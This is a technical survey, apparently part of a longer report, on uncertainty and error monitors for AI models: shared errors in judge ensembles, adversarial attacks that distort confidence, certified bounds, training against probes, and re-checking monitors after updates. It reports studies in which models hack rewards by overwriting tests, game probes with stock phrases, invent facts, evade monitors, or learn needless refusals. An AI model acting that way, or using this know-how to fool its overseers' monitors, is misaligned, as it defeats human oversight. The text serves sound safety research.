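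Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models with five seeds each. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles worked better when their members came from different runs. These ensembles still failed when every member made the same mistake. Optimizing for helpfulness led to formulaic answers, and optimizing for factual accuracy led to overly short summaries.

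The difference in data probably explains much of the difference in results. Coste and colleagues' labels came from the same large model that judged the outcome, so they had no systematic bias for all five models to learn. Human preference data can contain such biases, and training more models with different seeds doesn't remove them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement misses shared errors. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + u_j, where c is common to all the judges and the u_j are independent. Then

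variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

The shared part c does not appear in the second formula. With five judges, Var(c) = 0.25, and Var(u) = 0.75, the average error has a variance of 0.40 and the expected disagreement is 0.60. If the variance of the shared part grows to 0.90 and that of the independent part shrinks to 0.10, expected disagreement falls to 0.08, which would make the judges look more reliable even though the variance of their average error rises to 0.92.

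Selecting the candidate with the highest average score favors candidates that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner among K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where v is the variance of the judges' average error. The proof assumes that the errors have light tails and average zero for each prompt. With 16 candidates and the first panel of five judges, the limit is 1.49. A hundred such judges would lower it only to 1.19, because averaging doesn't reduce the error that the judges share.

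An operator can't determine c from the scores alone. If an answer's true quality were one point lower and every judge's error one point higher, the scores would not change. The operator therefore needs outside evidence of quality, such as a test that checks answers exactly. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its errors would look like errors shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with independent errors.

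Penalizing disagreement favours answers the judges agree on, including those they all overrate. Disagreement then becomes less useful as a monitor, because it misses a larger share of the remaining errors. But it can give a useful warning if nobody has optimized against it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when they trained a language model against one reward model, the average agreement between pairs of reward models fell. The average included pairs containing the reward model used in training.

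Using more varied judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average verdict of four language models, three of them from other developers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The reward didn't penalize disagreement among the judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have helped. Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly because their judges had low confidence in that kind of answer, and using a panel of judges did not prevent this.

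### Reranking a robot's movements

Selection can also raise a signal that doesn't indicate which candidate is better. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this with Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler features, to find features associated with success. They then had the robot repeatedly sample several short sequences of movements and carry out the one that scored highest on those features.

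The selected movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, compared with all four when Octo-Base ran without selection. Choosing movements at random also gave one success in four, so the features probably failed to help the robot rather than misled it, and most of the drop may have come from interrupting the model's normal sequence of movements. Four trials are too few to measure the drop precisely, but features that had distinguished successful from failed attempts in a small pilot did not visibly help choose between movements within an attempt.

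## Inputs designed to distort confidence

Best-of-n sampling selects overconfident errors by accident, whereas an adversary looks for them deliberately by choosing or altering the input. The adversary could be a customer who wants a false claim approved, or a stranger who plants text on a web page that an AI agent will read.

Good average calibration offers little protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Suppose a model answers a million ordinary questions with a confidence above 0.9, and 99% of these answers are right. The other 10,000 are confident errors. An adversary who finds some of the questions that cause them can submit only those, and every answer that passes the monitor will then be wrong. The operator therefore needs to know the worst case among all the inputs the adversary could use.

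### False confidence, false doubt and damaged rankings

An adversary can try to make a model too confident, so that the monitor accepts an answer it should have flagged. An adversary can also try to make the model too uncertain. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because its system has become uncertain about every patient.

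Inputs that make a model seem less confident than it should be can also let errors through. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 answers a day, and reviewers can check 600. If an adversary pushes a tenth of the other answers below the confidence threshold, the queue grows to 1,450, and the reviewers have to skip more than half of it. If the system withholds flagged answers instead, users get refusals to questions the model could have answered.

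An adversary can also damage the confidence ranking without changing any answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers when the 10 wrong answers have the lowest confidence, and when an adversary has given them the highest.

| Answers accepted | Wrong answers ranked last | Wrong answers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | 11% |
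| 50 | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so an operator who tracks only accuracy won't notice the attack. Making the threshold stricter, the natural response to a suspected problem, increases the error rate. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking, but that would fail as soon as the adversary stopped or attacked only some of the inputs.

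Most research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories and use the probability of the chosen category as their confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) measured the error rate on the images a classifier was most confident about, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of images kept). Barely visible changes to the photographs raised this average from 7% to 44% for one classifier, while its accuracy on the full set stayed at 76%. Ranking the images at random would have given 24%, and the worst possible ranking 58%.

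An attacker can raise or lower confidence on every input without knowing which answers are wrong, but needs that knowledge, or at least a good guess, to damage the ranking in this way.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting whether someone has tampered with an input is closely linked to classifying that input correctly, even though detection may seem easier.

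A model with a monitor is what Tramèr calls a detector, a classifier that can reject an input. A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within that distance. An ordinary classifier is robust only if it classifies all of these inputs correctly.

Tramèr shows how to turn a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that input.

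If an adversary has moved an input x by at most ε/2, anything the search finds is at most another ε/2 away, so it is within ε of x, where the detector never accepts a wrong answer. The search always finds something because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. Suppose the detector accepted a wrong answer for an altered input within ε of x. Every point within ε/2 of the altered input would then get the same wrong answer, including the point halfway to x. But that point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector cannot accept a wrong answer within ε of x.

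This makes it possible to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, is 90% robust when each colour value can change by up to 8 of 255 levels, this implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of up to 4 levels. The best classifiers at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector was claimed to be 75% robust, while the best classifier was 30% robust at half the distance. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attacks designed for that detector.

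Mathematically guaranteed results fit the theory much better. A classifier with a guaranteed robustness of 39% at 4 levels implies a detector with a guaranteed robustness of 39% at 8 levels, and the best guaranteed detector reached 37%.

The proof's construction searches all nearby inputs, which is infeasible for a modern neural network, so a fast, robust detector could exist without a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, so it does not cover some attacks, such as those that cover part of an image with a patch.

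The most important limit for a monitor is that the standard always counts rejecting an altered input as a success. A detector could meet the standard perfectly and still let an adversary flood the reviewers with rejected inputs. The reverse construction can also cause many rejections when nobody is attacking. A detector built from the classifier with 39% guaranteed robustness might correctly classify only 39% of unaltered images.

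### What adversarial training does to uncertainty estimates

Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers. At each step, the developer alters the training images to make the classifier's errors as large as possible, then trains the classifier to label the altered images correctly. The aim is to keep the predicted labels correct, so the effect on confidence is a by-product.

Ledda and colleagues analyse this effect for two categories, A and B. Suppose A is right with probability z, and an attack can lower the probability that the model assigns to the right category by β. If the model assigns α to A, its average loss under attack is

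−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

which is lowest at

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model's confidence is 0.82 instead of 0.90. Adversarial training therefore makes it underconfident on unaltered inputs. An attack that raises confidence by 0.1 would then bring this model to 0.92, but would bring a calibrated model from 0.90 to 1.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against false confidence. But part of this protection comes only from the model being less confident overall, and an operator who lowers the confidence threshold to match loses that part. Their argument about false doubt is stronger. With two categories, doubt is greatest exactly where the label changes, so a model whose label is hard to change is also hard to push into maximum doubt. Both arguments assume that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

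*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers with and without adversarial training. The table gives the ECE, computed with bins holding equal numbers of predictions, before and after the most damaging of four attacks on confidence, none of which changed a label. ImageNet contains photographs from 1,000 categories.

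| Classifier | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.037 | 0.472 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.207 | 0.256 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training prevented most of the damage and had modest drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary classifier was under attack, although recalibration might correct much of this.

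An attack can lower calibration error. When Emde and colleagues raised an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier's confidence in all its predictions, its expected calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.009, because the classifier had been underconfident.

The effect on ranking is less encouraging. Galil and El-Yaniv report no significant gain from adversarial training, based on one classifier. It did help against very small changes, where the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 14%, compared with 29% after ordinary training. When the permitted changes were ten times larger, the rates were 57% and 55%. Averaging the predictions of ten networks, instead of using a single network, reduced the average error rate from 27% to 13% for the smaller changes, but only from 56% to 51% for the larger ones.

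Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers and measured how far an attack could move the entropy of each prediction. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can be at most 2.30, the gap between the lowest and highest values reached averaged 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the model, excluding one model on which the attacks were unreliable. An adversary could therefore still move the entropy, but usually over a limited part of its range.

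A separate test measured whether entropy still works as a monitor, which this range does not show. The test used the entropy of six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers to distinguish familiar images from images of objects absent from their training data. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 before the attack. After it, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 for five classifiers and 0.35 for the sixth. According to the group's earlier work, small changes to unfamiliar images can make an undefended model more certain about all of them than about any familiar image. Adversarial training therefore prevents complete failure but usually leaves a weak monitor.

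### Certified bounds on confidence

Testing against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a given size. Computing the exact worst case is infeasible for modern networks, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, so the usual method replaces the classifier with one that is easier to analyse. Randomized smoothing does this by adding random noise to many copies of an image and averaging the classifier's outputs. A small change to the image has a limited effect on this average, because the noisy copies of the original and the altered image overlap heavily.

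Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the method from labels to confidence. Let p be the average confidence over the noisy copies, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For any change of size R or less, the new average confidence lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

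Suppose a right answer has a confidence of 0.90, a wrong one has 0.60, and σ is 0.25. For changes up to R = 0.10, the right answer stays above 0.81 and the wrong one below 0.75, so a threshold of 0.78 is sure to separate them. For R = 0.25, the right answer could fall to 0.61 and the wrong one could rise to 0.89, so the order is no longer certain. In general, these bounds guarantee that an answer with confidence p stays ahead of one with confidence q if

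R < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The closer two answers are in confidence, the smaller the change their order is guaranteed to survive. Certificates therefore offer little protection to a monitor whose scores have bunched together during training.

Kumar and colleagues also derive tighter bounds that use the whole distribution of confidence over the noisy copies. If every possible noisy copy gave a confidence of 0.55, no change to the image could alter the average. The simple formula does not use the distribution, so even in this case it guarantees a confidence above 0.50 only for changes smaller than 0.03.

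These guarantees take a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image for a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability. The guarantees also cover only small changes. With σ = 0.25, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, that label is certified only for changes up to about 0.95. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows every colour value to change by about 0.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is over the limit. More noise extends the range but makes the classifier less accurate and weakens the guarantees for small changes.

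A certificate guarantees only that confidence will stay within certain limits, not that it was accurate to begin with, so Emde and colleagues also bounded the worst possible calibration. The Brier score is worst when every right answer has the lowest confidence its certificate allows and every wrong answer has the highest. In the example with R = 0.25, this would raise the average Brier score of the two answers from 0.19 to 0.48.

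The worst case for ECE is harder to find, because changing an answer's confidence can move it into a different bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, so their results are estimates rather than strict guarantees. They also tried training the classifier on images altered to damage its calibration instead of its accuracy. The table shows results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which no change of the given size can alter that label. The last column gives the better of two versions of the calibration-based training.

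| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The new training helped most against large changes, where the estimated worst case remained too high to be of much use. At a size of 0.05, the estimate was low enough to be useful, but a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each colour value by about a quarter of one level. On ImageNet, the new training brought an improvement of only 1–2%.

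### How far the results carry over to language models

The arithmetic of a damaged ranking applies to any confidence signal. The measurements and guarantees for image classifiers are harder to transfer to text, because text has no equivalent of a barely visible change in brightness, and an open-ended question can have several right answers.

Altered prompts can also make language models report too little confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that such prompts lowered stated confidence by up to 30% on average and often changed the models' answers. They also found that most common defences were ineffective or made things worse. Their experiments covered older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

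Tramèr's argument can apply to text if an adversary may replace a limited number of words, since the number of differing words is a true measure of distance. A detector that is robust to four replaced words would imply a classifier that is robust to two. However, that classifier would need an enormous search, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about three trillion ways to replace two words in a 50-word question. The argument also assumes that the replacements don't change the right answer, but replacing "always" with "never" can reverse it.

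Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, drop the limit on distance and limit computing resources instead. The adversary can submit any input, which is closer to how people use language models. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands all attackers with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources. The guarantee is weak in practice. For one choice of parameters, a successful defence may still get up to 54% of the attacker's inputs wrong, or even more if it flags those inputs at a rate that differs from the rate for ordinary inputs by just 0.1 percentage points.

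The defence in this proof works partly by flagging inputs that two models label differently, since at most one label can be right. In open-ended generation, two different answers may both be valid, so the proof doesn't carry over. Gluch and colleagues construct an artificial generative task that has neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence when one side's advantage is slightly smaller. A defender can still succeed on this task by doing extra computation after the input arrives. The result depends on cryptographic assumptions.

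Monitors based on agreement or semantic entropy also do extra computation for each input, but the theorem does not show that drawing more samples is the right kind of computation. Results for defences that do extra computation per input are mixed. Gluch and colleagues report that Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they had more computation per query, with some exceptions. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested several image defences that adapt to each input, and none improved on fixed defences.

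Certificates from randomized smoothing do not transfer directly either. *Position* (2025) explains that they cover changes made by adding to the input's values, such as small shifts in colour. Replacing or inserting words in a prompt is not such a change.

Recent defences for language models therefore rely on measurements instead of guarantees. *CaliDist* (2026) adds distracting information to a question and adjusts the model's confidence according to how much its answer and confidence change. Even without distractions, the model was less accurate on questions where its predictions were less stable, so instability is evidence of error. The method resembles Tramèr's detector, which rejects an input if a nearby one gets a different answer. However, *CaliDist* tries only a few variations, so an adversary could look for an input on which they have no effect.

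Other defences look for signs of tampering in the prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks token entropy through the prompt and raises an alarm when the accumulated change crosses a threshold. In one of its examples, the method detected an adversarial passage that a comparison method missed. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, combine entropy with other measures of uncertainty and with geometric features. The combination worked better than any single feature and reduced attack success rates by up to 62% on the kinds of questions used in training. Tramèr's review suggests testing both methods against an adversary who can see the detector and search for inputs that get past it.

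## Training a model on a probe and keeping the probe as a monitor

A developer can train a model to make fewer errors by using a probe's estimates of error as a reward. The developer may also want to keep the probe as a monitor after training. If the probe then flags fewer errors, either the model is making fewer errors or the probe has become worse at detecting them.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in this way to train Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false claims as fact. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

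### How the method works

The researchers first collected about 77,000 long answers from the model on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro split these into about 5 million factual claims and checked each claim twice with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and judged 23% to be unsupported. For the rest, there was too little information or the two verdicts differed.

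They then fitted two detection probes. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. If that probability is at least 0.7, the system flags the claim and shows it to the model in a separate prompt. The model chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a short passage to match. Before training, the model kept 39% of unsupported claims, and only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error.

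Two reward probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate the probability that a passage resolves the error. The researchers fitted them on Gemini's grades of about 490,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a correction was its probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so their reward was at most 0.65, and an adjustable deduction kept the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Unreadable passages received a penalty of 0.2 points, while vague passages and decisions to keep the claim received no reward.

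Training lasted 360 steps. Throughout, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

### Where the drop in hallucinations came from

The complete system, which included the detection probes and best-of-32 sampling, reduced hallucinations by 58%. In the sampling step, the reward probes helped choose among 32 passages for each flagged claim. The table shows how the number of hallucinated claims per answer fell.

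| Stage | Hallucinated claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Resolved errors subtracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points in the second row would remain if an operator switched off the probes. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it didn't achieve them by making fewer claims. In a single run, supervised fine-tuning on the same labelled passages produced no such improvement.

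Most of the reduction came from placing corrections in the answer while the model was still writing it. This stops later claims from building on an error and may make the model more careful in general. It also works on the original model, without the training, where Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the research, puts the effect at about 25%. But in about 3% of answers, a bad intervention derailed the rest of the answer. In one answer about a US Supreme Court case, the model wrongly denied any knowledge of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

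The last 13 points are a net figure. The model resolved about 3.1 errors per answer, but it also changed 0.9 correct claims that the detector had wrongly flagged, which the paper counts as new errors. The original model had kept 37% of such claims, but the trained model kept almost none because keeping a claim never earned a reward.

### Whether the detection probes still work

On the trained model, with corrections placed in the answers, 85% of the claims the detector flagged were hallucinations (precision), and it caught 56% of all hallucinations (recall). The probe that classifies claims had earlier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but the later figures don't mean that training damaged the probe.

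AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, while precision and recall describe a single threshold, which the researchers did not tune for this test. If the scores of true and false claims are normally distributed with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.94, a threshold that catches 56% of false claims would flag about 2% of true ones. About 16% of the claims in these answers were false, so precision would be 0.84, almost the same as the measured value.

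The two tests also used different inputs. For validation, Gemini marked the boundaries of each claim, and the probe read the original model's activations. In the final test, the other detection probe had to find the boundaries, and both probes read the trained model's activations. The system could therefore miss an error because it never located the claim.

The paper's full results allow a fairer comparison, using the same procedure and threshold before and after training. When corrections were kept out of the answers, recall was 0.62 for the original model and 0.61 for the trained one, and false alarms rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. When corrections were placed in the answers, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.56. That drop may be partly due to a change in the remaining errors, since a correction alters everything the model writes after it.

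The detection probes worked almost as well after training as before, but training never rewarded the model for evading them. The probes selected which claims the model would reconsider, and the reward depended only on what the model wrote about those claims. This is good evidence that a probe can keep working after training on a related task, but it doesn't show what happens when the probe itself supplies the reward.

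### Whether the reward probes still work

Training put direct pressure on the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues tested them by having the trained model write 32 passages about each flagged claim. They kept the passages with the most common action (keep, retract or correct) and used the probes to choose among them, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's own. The chosen passages resolved about 55% of the detected errors either way. The paper describes this as a test on one seed, but its results table lists three, all with nearly the same outcome.

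The probes therefore ranked the trained model's outputs about equally well on old and new activations, but this doesn't show that they ranked outputs as well as before training. Both sets of activations came from the same new passages, which training had shaped to score well on the probes. Using the probes to choose among 32 passages raised the share of resolved errors from 17% to 31% on the original model, but only from 52% to 55% on the trained model. The trained model's passages may have become too similar for the choice to matter much, or training may have made the probes much worse at telling good passages from bad ones. Measuring the probes' AUROC on the new passages would help distinguish these explanations.

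The experiment also covers only one model and a fairly short training run. Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers. If it tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as correct, the probes will learn to do the same, training may encourage such claims, and the evaluation will miss them. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point" on whether probes used in training remain useful for monitoring.

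### What a frozen copy prevents

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why it matters how a probe enters training. Let s(y) be the probe's score for a text y, and π(y) the probability that the model writes it. The average score changes with the model's weights according to

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)].

The term with log π makes high-scoring texts more likely. The term with ∇s changes the score of a given text by changing the activations that the probe reads, even if the text is as inaccurate as before.

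A developer can leave out the ∇s term by treating the score as a plain number. If the probe reads the current model, the activations for a given text still shift during training, and reinforcement learning can favour shifts that happen to raise the score. If the probe instead reads a permanently frozen copy of the model, each text has a fixed score, so the model can raise its score only by writing something different. In the runs that Fel and colleagues evaluated, the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score and became much less reliable when one did.

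*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained directly against a probe can learn to defeat it when the probe stays fixed during training.

A frozen copy also can't stop a model from learning to write text that the probe overrates. For example, a model got high scores from the frozen scorer of self-certainty by appending solved problems to its answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, found something similar with a probe for correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the number puzzle Countdown. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and when the system answered only the highest-scoring half of the puzzles, 98% of its answers were right.

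They then trained the model for 100 more steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. An average of 0.99 means that at least nine tenths of the answers scored 0.9 or higher, although about two thirds were wrong. In another run, started from an earlier version of the model, every answer eventually contained stock phrases that had often appeared with correct solutions in the probe's training data.

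Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer solved the problem, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy was 62%, about the same as with the check alone. However, this solution needs an answer key.

Prasad and colleagues' reward probes may have fared better for several reasons. Their model was much larger, their reward included separate checks for readable and specific passages, and they penalized changes to the model more heavily. Yeung and Ramaswamy also replaced their frozen copy with a newer one in each round, so the activations could drift. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

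### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers object to any training on internal signals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 statement of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalizing a model for setting off a detector partly removes bad reasoning and partly favours bad reasoning that is harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called such training "the most forbidden technique", argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve its internals for detecting misbehaviour.

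The argument against training on a probe and keeping it as a monitor is strong because the alarm rate would not reveal the monitor's failure. If nobody has trained on a probe, a low alarm rate is some evidence that the model behaves well. After training on the probe, the alarm rate should be low whether the model has improved or learned to avoid detection. This problem is most serious for deception probes, because there may be no other way to discover what a model is hiding. Factual errors are easier to detect, since an operator can check a sample of the claims.

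Supporters reply that training on outputs has a similar flaw, because it rewards answers that look good. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* suggests that a model could find it harder to comply superficially when the training objective concerns its internals. Fel and colleagues add that it's often impossible to tell from outputs whether a model reached a decision for the right reason. For example, a model that screens job applications may recognize an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. For open-ended writing, another argument is that checking every claim during training can cost about 90 times as much as using a probe.

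They also point out that the information can remain in the model even when the probe is damaged. Fel and colleagues recovered most of the concepts they trained on by fitting new probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found the same for toxic language in models with about a billion parameters. In that study, toxic language also stayed much more detectable after preference training based on a probe's scores than after preference training based on a separate classifier.

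*In (highly contingent!) defense* agrees that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but sees more promise in systems where the reward cannot directly change the representations that the probe reads. Even there, if a model happens to find a form of deception that the probe misses, training will reinforce it. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model meets this condition during training, but if the operator later drops the copy to save computation, the monitor will read the trained model's activations, which the reward has altered.

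The disagreement is partly about whether developers would keep an independent signal out of training. Prasad and colleagues kept their detection probes out of the reward, but those probes read the same layers as the reward probes and learned from the same grader, so the two sets could share blind spots.

### Penalties, screening and probe design

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides evidence on how to use monitors during training. Its monitors target reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), not uncertainty. Its probes read the current model's activations instead of a frozen copy's.

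In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B could pass programming problems by overwriting the tests. When a probe or a second language model acting as a judge triggered a penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Simulated monitors were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their errors at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. They worked at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher accuracy before training.

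The rewards show why this matters. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that catches 90% of cheating, a cheating answer earns

3.5 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time and has a 10% chance of a false alarm earns

0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25.

Honesty earns a higher average reward than cheating only if the monitor catches more than 75% of cheating. If training produces a form of cheating that the monitor catches half the time, cheating earns an average of 2.0.

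Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively but put more pressure on the probe. Wong and colleagues measured this pressure by comparing the probe's scores on the original and trained models' activations for the same text. The more the penalty dominated the reward, the lower the probe tended to score the trained model's activations. With the strongest penalty, which grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost no correct answers.

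Screening is a gentler method in which the developer drops flagged answers from the training data, so the model gets neither a reward nor a penalty for them. This prevented the probe's scores from drifting, but some models still learned forms of cheating that the probe had never recognized. Screening therefore suits a developer who wants to keep the probe as a monitor, as long as something else catches what the probe misses.

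A probe can weaken during training even if the model stops cheating, so an operator who checks only for cheating might keep a badly weakened monitor. The researchers fitted a more specialized probe to examples of cheating from three earlier runs. Training on this probe was highly effective at suppressing cheating, both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The probe's scores did not drift in the repeated runs, but in the new runs it scored the same text 0.32 lower on the trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

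Keeping a second monitor out of training may not be enough either. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge that supplied the penalty and by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in training. Larger judges generally lost less accuracy, although all four had similar accuracy before training.

Another task in the study is closer to error detection. The model wrote short biographies, and the reward weighted the number of facts so heavily that inventing facts raised it. The table shows the share of claims that were true.

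| Model | True claims |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Trained without a monitor | 11% |
| Trained with the improved probe method | 11% |
| Trained with the improved judge method | 32% |
| Trained with a balanced reward and no monitor | 49% |

The probe had detected 68% of hallucinations in its own training data, but it detected only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to invent facts. This model was rewarded for making things up, whereas Prasad and colleagues' reward gave no such incentive, so theirs was a much easier test for a probe.

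## How a monitor can be checked and repaired after the model changes

When alarms become rarer after an update, the model may be making fewer errors or the monitor may be missing more of them. To find out which, the operator has to grade some of the new model's answers. The grades also help the operator choose a repair, because a new threshold can fix a shift in the scale of the uncertainty scores but can't help if the scores have become worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

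### Which answers to grade

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on two sets of requests. One set stays the same, so that differences between versions come from the system. The other is fresh, because users' requests also change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops.

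The fixed set allows a first check without any grading. The operator runs both versions on it and measures how often the outcome differs:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the outcome of request x under version t, such as an answer, an abstention or an escalation. If D is 8% on 500 requests, someone can look at the 40 that changed. But if the old version answered a question correctly and the new one answers it wrongly with equal confidence, the outcome is "answer" both times and D does not count it. *RADE* therefore pairs this statistic with grading for correctness.

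The graded sample has to include answers the monitor accepted, because they include every error it missed. Reviewers in a working system mostly see flagged answers, which show how many alarms are false but not how many errors the monitor missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a mix of ordinary, flagged and borderline cases. It also advises storing the threshold and the grader's version with each case, so the operator can later tell a change in the model from a change in the grading. If the sample contains extra flagged cases, the operator should weight each group by its share of real traffic before calculating AUROC or coverage.

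### How many grades a check needs

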